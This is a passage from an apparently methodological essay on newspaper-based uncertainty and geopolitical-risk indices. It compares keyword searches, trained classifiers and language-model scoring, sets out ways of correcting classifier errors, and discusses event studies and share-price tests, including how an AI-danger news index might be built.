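Other relevant articles lack the listed words. Keith and colleagues quote a sentence about hiring incentives that contains "unclear" instead of "uncertain". Iacoviello and Tong mention "armed confrontation", "military standoff" and "bellicose rhetoric" as geopolitical phrases that a word list may not cover. An AI story might describe how a chatbot found an unknown flaw in a browser and wrote working code to exploit it, and still not contain the words "risk", "threat" or "danger".

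Longer keyword lists help only up to a point. Keith and colleagues tried adding the words used most similarly to the original ones. This brought in "unclear" and "turmoil", which are useful, but also "growth", which is just as common in articles about gardening.

An article can contain all the right keywords without connecting them. Keith and colleagues describe one that mentions an economic downturn and a change of personnel in the administration but doesn't link the two. Human readers disagreed about whether to count it, while the EPU rule counts any article with the right words. Similarly, a report on a hospital recovering from a cyberattack might mention, six paragraphs later, the AI software that schedules its nurses. It would contain "AI", "attack" and probably "threat", but have nothing to do with what AI can do.

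Keyword searches can pick up articles about history and fiction, which use the same vocabulary as the news. The GPR search excludes "movie", "film", "anniversary" and similar words, but Iacoviello and Tong point out that a review of a war film may never use the word "movie", and a retrospective may not use "anniversary". The problem would be harder to fix for AI, since journalists often use science fiction to explain AI danger. If a careful report on an AI system's hacking skill opens with a line about the film *The Terminator*, excluding "film" would remove the report, but allowing the word would let in reviews of films about killer robots. The GPR list also excludes "game", which would remove coverage of capture-the-flag exercises.

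A yes-or-no rule gives a passing mention the same weight as a main subject. Iacoviello and Tong contrast an article headlined "The Price of War in Ukraine" with one that refers to a war on inflation in a subordinate clause. If both match the search, each adds one to the count. An AI-danger index built this way would give the same weight to a 5,000-word investigation of a model that had broken into a bank and a profile of a school superintendent who remarks near the end that some scientists think AI could wipe out humanity.

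Keyword searches also count good news as bad news. The GPR search matches both "the talks eased fears of war" and "the talks raised fears of war". Reyes (2026) addresses a related problem in a newspaper index of uncertainty about AI, in *The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty*. He separates "first-moment" coverage (in economists' usage, whether the expected effects are good or bad) from "second-moment" coverage (how widely the possible effects vary). Even cleanly separating good news from bad would not be enough for dangerous capabilities, because the same fact can be both. If an AI system finds 200 unknown flaws in a browser and the maker fixes them all, users are safer, but an attacker could use the same skill.

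Vocabulary also changes. Iacoviello and Tong's language-model index is higher than the keyword index in the 1960s and 1970s. They attribute this to period phrasing that the keyword list doesn't cover, although the model could also be overscoring old articles. They suggest newer dangers such as cyberwarfare may explain a smaller gap in recent years.

AI vocabulary changes much faster. A list from November 2025 could have included GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but not Mythos 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, which were in the news within a year. The term "AI" has also spread into articles about refrigerators, exam results and share prices. A search that combined old product names with the word "AI" would therefore both miss more relevant articles and pick up more irrelevant ones. The first error lowers the count and the second raises it, and the total doesn't show which is larger.

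### Replacing the keywords with a trained classifier

Keith and colleagues tested how the EPU series changes when a computer learns from the Chicago students' labels instead of following a word list. They used logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. It gives each of about 16,000 words a weight, adds up the weights of the words in an article, and converts the total into a probability that the article is about policy uncertainty. It ignores word order. They trained it on 1,844 articles from 1985 to 2007 and tested it on the same 687 later articles they had used to test the keywords.

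| | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 61% | 69% | 70% |
| Trained classifier | 69% | 72% | 76% |

The classifier is slightly better on every measure. It had been right on 88% of its training articles, so some of what it learned applied only to those articles.

Keith and colleagues then applied both methods to more than 1.8 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. The two series had a correlation of only 0.38. The method that was six percentage points more accurate produced a very different history of policy uncertainty from the other, and they call this result concerning for the validity of the keyword index.

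The low correlation shows that at least one of the two series is a poor measure, but not which one. There is good reason to suspect the classifier. It put the share of articles about economic policy uncertainty at about 20% when Keith and colleagues counted its yes-or-no labels, and about 40% when they averaged its probabilities. The 0.38 correlation is based on the averaged probabilities. Both figures are implausibly high for a newspaper that also prints sport, weddings and theatre reviews. Every article in the training set contained an economy word and an uncertainty word, and the students had marked about 42% of such articles as relevant. Keith and colleagues suspect that the classifier carried this high rate over to the whole newspaper.

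Using one newspaper also adds noise. When Keith and colleagues applied the original keyword method to the *New York Times* alone, the result had a correlation of only 0.68 with the official ten-paper index. A different method can also produce nearly the same series. They cite work by Azqueta-Gavaldón, who had a computer group articles into topics by the words that tend to occur together, matched the topics to the EPU categories by hand, and obtained a correlation of 0.94 with the original index.

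The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the EPU index. It is better evidence about how to build a replacement, because a classifier trained only on articles full of economic vocabulary can fail badly on the rest of the newspaper. The training articles for an AI-danger index would have to include many AI stories that are not about danger and some stories that are not about AI.

### The AI-GPR index

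Iacoviello and Tong use OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini, which is much better at interpreting text than keyword matching. They keep the older index's definition of geopolitical risk and change only how the computer applies it.

Even this method uses keywords in its first filter, which keeps any article that contains at least one of 37 words or their variants, including "war", "crisis", "nuclear", "refugee" and "treaty". The filter is deliberately loose and keeps 4.6 million (about 54%) of the 8.5 million articles that the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Chicago Tribune* published between 1960 and 2025, whereas the keyword search flags about 3% of the 8.5 million.

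The language model then receives the headline and the first 2,000 characters of each article, on the theory that journalists put the important facts first. The prompt, which is the written instruction that comes with every article, defines geopolitical risk and asks for a score from 0 to 1 "based only on what the article states or strongly implies". It describes five bands:

| Score | Description in the prompt, shortened |
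|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | no mention of geopolitical risk |
| 0.2–0.4 | minor tensions or isolated incidents |
| 0.4–0.6 | significant tensions or continuing regional conflicts |
| 0.6–0.8 | substantial discussion of a major war starting or escalating, or of active terrorist threats |
| 0.8–1.0 | extensive coverage of imminent or new war, or of a critical threat to international stability |

Obituaries and articles about films, books or anniversaries get 0 unless they explicitly mention current risks. Articles about elections and protests with no international consequences also get 0. Scoring all the articles cost about $450.

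To get the index for a day, Iacoviello and Tong add up the scores, divide by the number of articles the three papers published, and rescale so that the average for 1985–2019 is 100. Suppose the papers print 400 articles and the model scores 60 of them above zero: 20 at 0.2, 20 at 0.4, 10 at 0.6 and 10 at 0.8. The scores add up to 26, and 26 ÷ 400 is 0.065. If the average before rescaling was 0.052 for 1985–2019, the index is 125.

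The example day is invented, but its proportions are realistic, since about 15% of all articles score above zero and two-thirds of those get 0.2 or 0.4. The 40 low-scoring articles contribute 12 of the 26 points, or nearly half. Adding up the scores also makes five articles about minor disputes count as much as one about an imminent world war, though nothing in the prompt implies that the scale works that way.

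This design repairs several failures of keyword matching. The model can recognise a metaphor, a war film or an unlisted phrase, and it can give a passing mention a low score. A peace agreement can also score low, but never below zero, so good news lowers the index only by displacing other stories.

Iacoviello and Tong scored 1,050 articles themselves, and their scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the model's. They and the model agreed 91.6% of the time on whether an article contained any geopolitical risk, which gives a kappa of about 0.80 after allowing for chance agreement in the same way as the earlier audits. The model scored 315 articles above zero, but 42 of those (13.3%) were false positives, with a human score of zero. It also missed about 46 articles with a human score above zero, which implies a recall of about 86% among the articles it was given.

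The corresponding rate of wrong flags in the keyword audit was 21%, but the two audits used different standards. An article passed the keyword audit if it discussed high or rising tension, while any geopolitical risk was enough to pass the new one. All 42 wrong flags in the new audit had scores of 0.2 or 0.4, and nearly three-quarters had a score of 0.2. The prompt partly explains these errors, because it made 0.2 both the top of the band for "no mention" and the bottom of the band for minor tensions.

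The agreement between the model's scores and the human scores was similar in every decade, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.85. This is encouraging for an index that covers 65 years, but correlation doesn't measure whether the two sets of scores are at the same level. If the model had doubled every score it gave to articles from the 1970s, the correlation for that decade would be the same, but the index would be twice as high. Over the whole sample, the model's average score was 0.132, about 31% higher than the human average of 0.101. Comparing the averages decade by decade would show whether this excess is constant, in which case rescaling would correct it.

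The evidence about articles outside the first filter is weaker. Iacoviello and Tong drew 2,000 of them at random and had the same language model score them. It gave 0.9% a score above zero, and those scores averaged 0.26. They compare this with the 2.6% of relevant articles found outside the older keyword search, but that figure relies on human judgments. If the model fails to recognise some kind of geopolitical story, it would miss that kind outside the filter too, and the check would not reveal the error.

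The scores were fairly consistent across repeated runs and different models. Running GPT-4o-mini again on the 1,050 articles gave the same score at least 98% of the time. Three other OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, produced scores that correlated with the originals at 0.86 to 0.90. Using the full text instead of the first 2,000 characters made more difference, changing about 13% of the scores and raising the average from 0.129 to 0.153.

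### Measuring the errors and subtracting them

Carlson and Dell take a different approach, which works even with a poor classifier. People label a random sample of articles, the researcher calculates how far the classifier's total is off in that sample, and then subtracts the error from its total for all articles:

corrected share = share flagged among all articles − (share flagged in the sample − share that readers marked in the sample)

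Suppose an AI-danger index flags 6% of articles in both March and September, so it shows no change. Each month, readers label a random sample of 500 of the 10,000 articles.

| | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged among all 10,000 articles | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Flagged in the sample of 500 | 32 (6.4%) | 29 (5.8%) |
| Marked by readers in the sample | 35 (7.0%) | 55 (11.0%) |
| Estimated error | −0.6 points | −5.2 points |
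| Corrected share | 6.6% | 11.2% |

Coverage has risen by more than two-thirds, but the classifier did not detect the increase, perhaps because reporters had begun using a new system's name. The correction recovers the increase even if no one knows why the classifier missed it.

The corrected figure is less certain than the raw one appears to be, because it depends on 500 articles. Suppose that in September the classifier agreed with the readers on 24 relevant articles, missed 31 and wrongly flagged 5. The 95% margin of error is then about 2.3 percentage points either way. The readers' answers alone would give a margin of about 2.7 points, so even this bad classifier adds some information. A more accurate one would narrow the margin further, but the corrected figure is right on average even when the classifier is inaccurate.

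Every article must have a known, nonzero chance of being in the labelled sample. *The Measurement Revolution* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) criticises the common practice of labelling only articles that contain certain keywords and then applying the classifier to every article. A classifier's errors probably depend on the words in an article, so its accuracy on articles with the keywords may be a poor guide to its accuracy on the rest.

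When a subject is rare, researchers can read a larger share of the articles likely to cover it and weight the results accordingly. They might read one in ten articles that mention AI and one in 200 of the rest. Each error found in the first group then counts as ten, and each error in the second as 200. A few errors in the second group can therefore change the estimate a lot, but sampling that group is better than assuming it has no errors.

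Carlson and Dell tried the method on both older indices. For the EPU index, they trained a small neural network called ModernBERT on half of the Chicago labels and used the other half to measure errors. The neural classifier was right on 81.5% of articles and the keywords on 65.3%. The keywords' accuracy is poor, since the students marked about 42% of articles as relevant, and answering no every time would be right on roughly 58%. Yet the uncorrected index for 1985–2010 was only modestly too low in many years. The margins of error changed more, widening substantially once they included the uncertainty about the classifier's mistakes.

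The error in the GPR index is more serious. Keywords classified 66.2% of the labelled articles correctly, compared with 81.0% for a neural classifier. Carlson and Dell find that the keyword index substantially understates geopolitical risk as its creators defined it, because many articles that human readers had marked as relevant don't contain the required combinations of words. As in the original audit, the two world wars dominate the rises and falls of every version. Neither this correction nor the EPU one recovers the relevant articles that the original audits excluded for lacking certain keywords.

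Iacoviello and Tong argue that a good enough language model makes the correction largely unnecessary. Their index is higher than the keyword version, as is Carlson and Dell's corrected index, but this doesn't prove that the remaining error is small or constant. Iacoviello and Tong could estimate that error using the 1,050 human scores they already have.

People would want to use an AI-danger index as the news came in. Carlson and Dell note that a real-time index has to assume the classifier's errors are stable, since nobody can label articles that don't exist yet. That assumption is risky because AI vocabulary changes every few months. Labelling 500 new articles a month would limit the resulting error, but it would require reading 6,000 articles a year and delay the index by perhaps a few weeks.

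### Problems that come with the language model

A language model's criteria are harder to inspect than a keyword list because they are spread over millions or billions of numbers. Changing a few words in the prompt can also change the model's answers. Dell and Rambachan review evidence that the choice of prompt and model can alter the size of an estimated effect, its statistical significance, and even its sign. In one of the works they cite, Baumann and colleagues repeated the labelling tasks from 21 published studies and found that a handful of rewordings could make almost any hypothesis look statistically significant.

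This leaves room for abuse, deliberate or not. A researcher who expects AI danger to be rising could try "Does the article suggest that AI could help with a cyberattack?", then "Does the article state that AI can carry out a cyberattack?", and keep whichever shows the steeper rise. Both wordings sound reasonable, but the first would include a lot of speculation and the second would exclude most early warnings. Fixing the definition in advance and correcting each wording's results against the same human labels removes most of this freedom, since the corrected results should differ mainly in their margins of error.

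The high agreement in the AI-GPR tests doesn't show how much the scores depend on the prompt, because Iacoviello and Tong compared four models with a single prompt. The models' average scores on the same articles also differed, at 0.10 for GPT-4o and 0.17 for GPT-5-mini. Iacoviello and Tong say that such differences disappear when the index is rescaled, which is true if one model scores the whole archive. But companies retire old models, and an index that switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5-mini halfway through would jump by about 70% with no change in the news. Whoever maintained it would have to rescore the old articles or measure the gap on a sample that both models had scored.

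Agreement between models is also weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between people who work independently, because models may make the same mistakes. Suppose three models each mislabel 20% of articles. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would be wrong on only 0.8% of articles (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they made the same mistakes, all three would be wrong on 20%, but they would still agree on every article.

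Real models are somewhere in between. Carlson and Dell compared several models' labels with the Chicago students' and found that the models' errors were correlated, most strongly among the leading commercial models. Dell and Rambachan say this is probably because these models have similar designs, learn from much of the same text, and are trained in similar ways to give answers that people prefer. They also cite evidence that more capable models make more similar mistakes. All four models in the AI-GPR comparison are OpenAI's, so their agreement mostly shows that the choice among that company's models matters little.

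A language model's training text also usually includes accounts of how past events turned out, which may affect how it scores old articles. Human readers also know how famous events ended, but a model may have read about thousands of obscure ones as well. When GPT-4o-mini scores an October 1962 article about Soviet missiles in Cuba, it has almost certainly learned from texts stating that the crisis ended without a war. It might give an August 2001 article about al-Qaeda a higher score than a reader at the time would have. The instruction to use only what the article states may reduce this effect, but nobody can confirm from the scores alone that the model has followed it.

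Carlson and Dell explain that researchers who only want to describe past coverage can use a random sample of human labels from the same period to find and correct the resulting errors. The errors become a problem when researchers use the model's performance on past articles to predict how it will do on future ones. Suppose a model trained in late 2026 scores articles from 2023 that warn about AI hacking. It may give high scores to warnings that came true and low scores to those that didn't, and the index would then appear to have predicted the arrival of Astra. A fairer test would use only articles published after the model's training text ends, or an older model that learned nothing about the outcome, though either choice leaves a short record for AI.

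### When the article itself is wrong or late

All these repairs bring the computer's answer closer to the one a careful person would give after reading the same article, but even a perfect reading reproduces whatever is wrong with the article.

Some articles report capabilities late. Astra could already do whatever OpenAI's tests had measured before the company announced its conclusion in August 2026. Even if a language model had scored every article perfectly, a news index would have shown the change only after the announcement.

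Other articles are mistaken. Suppose a start-up announces that its AI system has designed a working virus, 50 newspapers report the claim, and a month later outside scientists show that the design could never have worked. Human readers and the language model would both give the original articles high scores, so Carlson and Dell's method would estimate an error of zero and leave the spike in place. Articles about the correction might add to the spike, since they too would discuss AI and viruses.

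Similarly, in 2002 and early 2003, many newspapers reported that Iraq had stocks of chemical and biological weapons. After the invasion, the American-led search found only old munitions from before 1991. An index of geopolitical risk correctly rose on those reports, because a war was coming. But an index of how close Iraq was to using such weapons would have wrongly risen on the same articles, even if they had been read just as accurately.

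## Whether the indices move with known events and markets

Human readers can check whether a computer has sorted articles correctly, but this doesn't show whether the resulting index rises when something happens in the world. To test that, economists compare the index with dated events and share prices. There are two ways to compare it with events, and people often confuse them.

### Labelling peaks and studying events

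Researchers commonly check an index against known events by plotting it, finding the peaks, and labelling each one with what happened at the time. Caldara, Conlisk and colleagues (2022) do this for the GPR index since 1970 in *The Effect of the War in Ukraine on Global Activity and Inflation*. The Federal Reserve's text description of their chart lists ten labels: the Yom Kippur War, the Soviet-Afghan War, the Falklands War, Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, the Gulf War, the Bosnian War, 11 September, the Iraq War, the Paris terrorist attacks and Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

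The labels are somewhat reassuring, because a high peak in a month when nothing happened would be a bad sign. But they are easy to produce, since there is almost always a war, a bombing or a failed summit somewhere. Labelling gives a rough idea of what the audits call precision (the share of peaks with a real event behind them) but not of recall (the share of real events that produce a peak), because it starts from the peaks and cannot reveal an event that left none. The Second Congo War of 1998–2003, one of the deadliest conflicts since 1945, is not among the ten labels.

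An event study starts with the events instead. The researcher takes a list of them from a source that doesn't depend on the index and fixes a date for each. Before looking at the index, she also chooses a window in which to look for a response, such as the ten days after each event, and a normal period for comparison. She then averages the difference in the index between the window and the normal period over all the events, including those that had no effect. Repeating the calculation with random dates shows how often a difference of that size occurs by chance.

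### What moves the EPU index

Baker and colleagues mostly label the peaks in their index with known events. The index has clear spikes around the two Gulf wars, close presidential elections, the 11 September attacks, the collapse of Lehman Brothers and the bank rescue of 2008, the debt-ceiling dispute of 2011, and the "fiscal cliff" of late 2012, when large tax rises and spending cuts were due to take effect together.

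The absence of a peak during the US government shutdowns of 1995 and 1996 is more informative. Only 1% of the about 8,000 articles on the shutdowns mention both the economy and uncertainty, mainly because fewer than 2% mention uncertainty at all. The index therefore does not simply rise with the volume of news about political conflict.

It is less certain that economic policy uncertainty really was low that winter. A reporter may describe a shutdown as an "impasse" with "no end in sight", and the search would miss the article. The count would be low if few people were worried about economic policy, but also if many were and the word list missed it. Someone would have to read a sample of the 8,000 articles to find out.

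Landowska and colleagues apply the same idea to Poland. They count the index as reacting to an event if its reading is at least one standard deviation above its baseline (z ≥ 1), and they include heavily covered events with no specific economic-policy content as controls. By this rule, the index did not react to Poland's entry into the European Union in May 2004 (z = +0.1) or to the dispute over judicial reform in July 2017 (z = −1.6).

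The rule is lenient, since about one month in six would pass it by chance if readings followed a bell curve. The −1.6 may also reflect a response to the news, because heavy coverage of the courts could have pushed out articles about economic policy and lowered the index. An AI-danger index could fall during a war or an election for the same reason, even while AI systems were becoming more capable.

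A footnote in Baker and colleagues' work describes their closest thing to a true event study. They combined their indices for 12 countries with data on 62 national elections, mostly compiled by Julio and Yook. On average, a country's index is 16 log points (about 17%) higher in the month of an election than in its other months. The t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) is 5.3, and researchers usually treat anything above about 2 as unlikely to be chance. Close elections raise the index slightly more.

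This answers the complaint that researchers choose events after seeing the peaks, because nobody picked these elections for their effect on the index. But elections are an easier case than dangerous AI capabilities, which have no scheduled arrival date. People usually know an election's date well in advance and know what is uncertain about it.

### Six geopolitical crises

Iacoviello and Tong plot daily values of the keyword index and their AI-GPR index, in which a language model scores the articles, around six crises: the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, the Gulf War of 1991, the 11 September attacks of 2001 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. They find that the AI-GPR index captures the rise in risk but fluctuates less from day to day, perhaps because its scores depend less on which words reporters use. From 1960 to 2025,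 the AI-GPR index's highest daily value is 718, compared with 1,200 for the keyword index.

A smoother series is better only if the jumps it removes were noise, and we can't tell from the charts whether they were. The six crises are also among the most famous of the past 65 years, so almost any count of war news would rise during them. A harder test would use lesser crises or a list drawn up by someone else.

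Caldara and Iacoviello compare their GPR index with International Crisis Behavior, a political-science database that covers 476 crises from 1918 to 2015. The index and the monthly number of crises move together to some extent in the early 1960s and during the Gulf War and the Iraq War. They diverge in the mid-1990s, when the database shows more trouble than the index. Caldara and Iacoviello explain that the database includes crises that may have received little press coverage. That explanation is fair, but it also means that a real crisis can have little effect on the index.

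*Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025) compares the GPR index with a measure built from recorded conflict events. Both rise with the Vietnam War and the war in Ukraine. Between 2017 and 2021, however, the event-based measure rises with the trade war and technology restrictions between the United States and China, while the GPR index stays flat because its keywords describe military threats. Labelling the GPR index's peaks would not reveal this gap, because the index has no peak in that period.

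Caldara and Iacoviello also checked whether big news of any kind moves their index. They found little correlation with coverage of natural disasters or of sporting events such as the Olympics and the World Series. The index is therefore unlikely to simply follow how eventful the news is, although exaggerated coverage of war could still raise it.

### Share prices

Another objection is that researchers often learn about the events from the same newspapers used to build the index. If newspapers exaggerate a crisis, both the peak in the index and the label researchers give it will reflect the exaggeration. Share prices come from a different source, so they are a useful check.

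Baker and colleagues listed every day from 1900 to 2012 on which the S&P index of US shares rose or fell by more than 2.5%. They read the next day's reports on each move in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* and recorded whether the journalists attributed it to policy. They reasoned that policy news should cause large moves more often when policy is more uncertain. The yearly number of policy-driven moves has a correlation of 0.78 with the yearly EPU index.

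This evidence is only partly independent of the press. The date and size of each move come from the market, but the explanation comes from two of the six newspapers in the long-run EPU index. If journalists became more interested in policy, they might write more articles that match the search and also attribute more market moves to policy.

The count of policy-driven moves also rises whenever markets become more volatile. Suppose a calm year has 5 large moves, 2 of them due to policy, and a crisis year has 50, of which 20 are due to policy. Policy explains 40% of the moves in both years, but the count is ten times as high in the crisis year. The 1930s and the years during and after the 2007–2009 recession stand out in both series, and two such episodes can account for much of the correlation between them. Comparing the share of moves due to policy, as well as the number, would be a stricter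 test.

Iacoviello and Tong use weekly returns instead, comparing the change in the index with the excess return on US shares (the return above the interest on a safe investment) over 3,438 weeks from 1960 to 2025. When the change in the AI-GPR index is one standard deviation higher, the week's return is 0.13 percentage points lower on average (t = −3.55). With the keyword index, the difference is 0.09 points (t = −2.50).

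They attribute the larger figure to more accurate classification. Misclassified articles add random movement to an index, which makes its relationship with anything else look weaker than it is. The explanation is plausible, but the two estimates differ by 0.04 points, about the standard error of either, so the difference could be chance.

Iacoviello and Tong extended the data by 14 weeks in their conference slides of 30 March 2026. The estimate for the AI-GPR index barely changed (−0.136), but its standard error rose from 0.038 to 0.057. The t-statistic is therefore about −2.4, no stronger than the one originally reported for keywords. Fourteen more weeks of data are very unlikely to explain that increase in the standard error, so the method of calculating it probably changed.

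The relationship is also very weak in practical terms, with changes in the AI-GPR index accounting for 0.4% of the variation in weekly returns. This is not a serious flaw, since share prices move for many reasons, but it means that a fall in the market is almost no evidence of whether the index was right that week.

Iacoviello and Tong then divide each change in the index into a part predictable from the previous four weeks and an unexpected part. The estimates are −0.27 (standard error 0.13) for the predictable part and −0.12 (standard error 0.06) for the unexpected part, and they conclude that investors care most about danger that lasts. But the two estimates are too imprecise to establish that one effect is larger than the other.

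None of these results shows that investors could have used the index as a warning, because the returns and the changes in the index come from the same week. Printed newspapers report most events a day late, so investors have usually reacted before the index changes. Caldara and Iacoviello therefore match each day's return with the following day's index when they study daily share prices.

### Did the index rise before the event?

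For an index meant to measure how close a danger is, when it rises matters more than how high. An index that moves only after each crisis has begun can still produce a chart with a tall, correctly labelled peak for every crisis. The invented figures below describe two such events, for an index that normally varies by about 20 points around an average of 100.

| Average of the index | Event with a build-up | Surprise event |
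|---|---|---|
| Normal period, 120 to 31 days before | 100 | 100 |
| Last 30 days before | 150 | 102 |
| First 10 days after | 300 | 400 |

Only the event with a build-up has a rise in the 30 days before it, which is what an AI-danger index would need to show. The surprise event would still look like the greater success on a labelled chart because its peak is higher.

For months before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the US government published intelligence about Russian troops near the border and warned that they might attack, so newspapers had plenty to report. According to Caldara and colleagues, the threats series of the GPR index surged between January and March 2022, then fell in April and May. The acts series spiked after the invasion and declined more slowly. In March, the overall index reached one of its highest values in 50 years.

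The surge in threats is good evidence that the index can respond to a growing danger, but it overstates how much warning the index gave, because it covers the weeks on both sides of the invasion and some of the March articles were about whether the war would spread. A proper event study would use only the daily values up to 23 February and compare them with a normal period. Caldara and colleagues also show that companies' discussions of the war with investors followed a similar path to the newspaper index, which suggests that firms shared the concern expressed in the press.

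The invasion is a fairer test of the keyword index than the other five crises because Caldara and Iacoviello last changed their search terms in 2021, before the war started, and so could not have chosen them to fit it. The invasion does not have this advantage as a test of the AI-GPR index, because GPT-4o-mini was trained on text written after it began.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 had no comparable public build-up. An intelligence briefing in August had warned President Bush that Osama bin Laden was determined to strike in the United States, but it remained secret until 2004. *The impact of geopolitical risk on the international agricultural market* (2024) reports that the GPR index rose sharply and soon peaked after the attacks, with the acts series far above the threats series. The danger had existed for months while the hijackers trained, but newspapers didn't know about the plot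 and could not report it.

The Cuban Missile Crisis shows that a known danger can be missing from the news. Iacoviello and Tong date the crisis from 16 October 1962, when President Kennedy learned of the Soviet missile sites, but he did not tell the public until the evening of 22 October. The *New York Times*, one of the three newspapers in their index, worked out part of the story before then and held it back at his request. Better computer analysis of the articles could not have detected the crisis during those days.

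A rise in an index can count as a warning or a reaction depending on which event the researcher compares it with. The daily GPR index spiked on 8 April 1986, when the United States accused the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi of sponsoring terrorism against Americans. The bombing of a Berlin discotheque three days earlier had prompted the accusation, and American aircraft bombed Libya a week after it, on 15 April. A researcher who chose the event after seeing the spike could present it as an early warning of the air strikes or a late response to the discotheque bombing.

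Smoothing can also create a false warning. Iacoviello and Tong's long-run charts use 90-day averages. If each average is centred on its date, the line starts to rise in late July 2001 because the average already includes days after 11 September. Averaging only the preceding 90 days avoids this but makes the index slower to respond. Testing the daily values is better, and the *AI-GPR Index* data page provides them from 1960 for both the language-model and the keyword versions.

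Even daily values may include information that nobody had at the time, because Caldara and Iacoviello revise recent figures and update the daily series only once a week. But they keep old versions of the data on their website, so a researcher can check the values published just before an event.

The best evidence that these indices do more than react to events is the threats series, which Caldara and Iacoviello separate from coverage of wars and attacks that have already begun. Its rise around the invasion of Ukraine supports this view. But an attack also leads newspapers to write about possible future attacks, and Caldara and Iacoviello report that coverage of terrorist threats spiked after 11 September and stayed high. A word such as "threat" therefore doesn't show that an article was written before the event.

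The threats series can also rise when no war follows. According to *The impact of geopolitical risk on the international agricultural market*, it swung widely at fairly high levels between 2018 and 2022, while the acts series stayed low. Some of those dangers may have been real and then receded, perhaps because governments responded to them. In the spring of 2021, for example, Russia massed troops near Ukraine and then announced it was pulling them back. A reader who saw the index rise that spring could not have known that the invasion was still ten months away.

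A test of whether an index gives warning therefore has to check every large rise in the index as well as every event. Suppose the threats series crosses some fixed level 12 times in a decade, and a war begins within three months of 3 of those crossings. If the decade had 4 wars, the index rose before 3 of them, but 9 of its 12 alarms were false. A chart that labelled only the 3 successes would hide the false alarms. These rates are reliable only with a fair number of events, and an AI-danger index would have very few, since OpenAI first placed a model at its Critical threshold for cyberattacks only in September 2026.

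## Whether the indices agree with other measures and predict economic outcomes

Economists also compare the EPU and GPR indices with other measures of uncertainty and check whether investment and hiring fall after the indices rise. These tests use hundreds of months of data instead of a handful of events.

### Agreement with other measures

Baker and colleagues report the following correlations.

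| Series compared | What the comparison involves | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| EPU index and VIX | The VIX is the volatility that investors expect in US share prices over the next 30 days, calculated from option prices | 0.58 |
| Stock-market news index and VIX | The news index keeps the EPU's economy and uncertainty words but replaces the policy words with "stock price", "equity price" and "stock market" | 0.73 |
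| EPU index and Beige Book | The Beige Book is the Federal Reserve's summary, eight times a year, of what businesses tell its regional banks; the comparison uses its mentions of policy uncertainty | 0.54 |
| EPU index and macroeconomic uncertainty | This measure shows how hard the economy is to forecast, judged by the errors that statistical models make | 0.42 |
| EPU index from left-leaning papers and from right-leaning papers | Each version uses five of the ten newspapers | 0.92 |

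A correlation of 0.58 is ambiguous. If both series are free of error, it measures how closely policy uncertainty and expected stock volatility are related. But the correlation would also be 0.58 if the two quantities were perfectly correlated and random error made up about two-thirds of the variation in the EPU index (1 − 0.58² = 0.66).

The VIX and the EPU index differ partly because they cover different subjects. The VIX reacted more strongly to the Asian financial crisis, the WorldCom fraud and the collapse of Lehman Brothers, while the EPU index reacted more strongly to the Gulf wars, the election of new presidents, and fights over taxes and spending. Random error would not produce such a clear split between financial and political events. The stock-market news index, which changes only the topic words, has a correlation of 0.73 with the VIX, compared with 0.58 for the EPU index.

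Baker and colleagues call that result a proof of concept and say their first attempt at a word list could surely be improved. Still, a correlation of 0.73 means that the news index accounts for only about half of the variation in the VIX (0.73² = 0.53), even though reporters can look up market prices every day, and they have no such daily figure for what AI systems can do.

The Beige Book also has gaps. Its mentions of policy uncertainty hardly changed early in the financial crisis and began to rise only in the second half of 2009. It almost never mentions uncertainty about monetary policy, perhaps because businesses are talking to the Federal Reserve, which sets that policy.

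Researchers can easily interpret a low correlation as support for an index, as with the Polish one. Its monthly changes have a correlation of 0.26 with those of the US index and 0.25 with those of a global one. Landowska and colleagues take this as support for their finding that the index mainly reflects domestic uncertainty. That may be true, but random error would also lower the correlations. If the correlations had been 0.8, the researchers could have cited agreement with established indices instead. A comparison tests an index only if someone says beforehand which result would count against it.

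Comparing a version of the index built from left-leaning newspapers with one built from right-leaning newspapers tests for political bias. Baker and colleagues sorted the ten newspapers with a measure by Gentzkow and Shapiro, which is based on whether a newspaper more often uses phrases typical of Republicans in Congress, such as "death tax", or of Democrats, such as "estate tax". If each side exaggerated uncertainty when the other party held the presidency, the two versions would diverge. They correlate at 0.92, so bias of this kind can't explain much of the index's movement. The correlation could still be that high with a small, steady bias, because crises move both versions far more than bias would. Comparing the gap between them under Democratic and Republican presidents would be a more sensitive test.

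The test also can't detect mistakes that both groups of papers make, such as repeating the same exaggerated company announcement.

### Firms that sell to the government

A firm that depends on government orders has more reason than most to delay investment when policy is uncertain. Baker and colleagues used federal contract records to estimate how much of each firm's revenue comes from the government. Makers of guided missiles and space vehicles get 78% of their revenue this way and makers of ordnance 39%, while most industries get very little.

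They then compared firms within the same period, which removes the effects of a recession or general scare that are common to all firms. The comparison also accounts for permanent differences between firms.

Their estimates can be applied to the 135% rise in the EPU index between 2006 and 2012. Compared with a firm that sells nothing to the government, a firm with a quarter of its sales there would have:

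- expected share-price volatility about 5% higher;
- a quarterly investment rate 0.68 percentage points lower, where the median rate is 4.2%;
- annual employment growth 4.6 percentage points lower, where the average is 3.4%.

When Baker and colleagues used both the EPU index and the VIX to explain why volatility rises more at firms that sell to the government, the EPU index still had an effect and the VIX had none. This is probably their best evidence that the index measures something about policy and not just general nervousness.

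Policy uncertainty often rises when politicians are discussing spending cuts, so a missile maker may invest less because it expects fewer orders, not because it is unsure. Baker and colleagues therefore controlled for forecasts of government purchases, and the investment estimate stayed at −0.032. When they instead controlled for actual purchases over the next three years, the estimate shrank to −0.024, so most of the effect remained.

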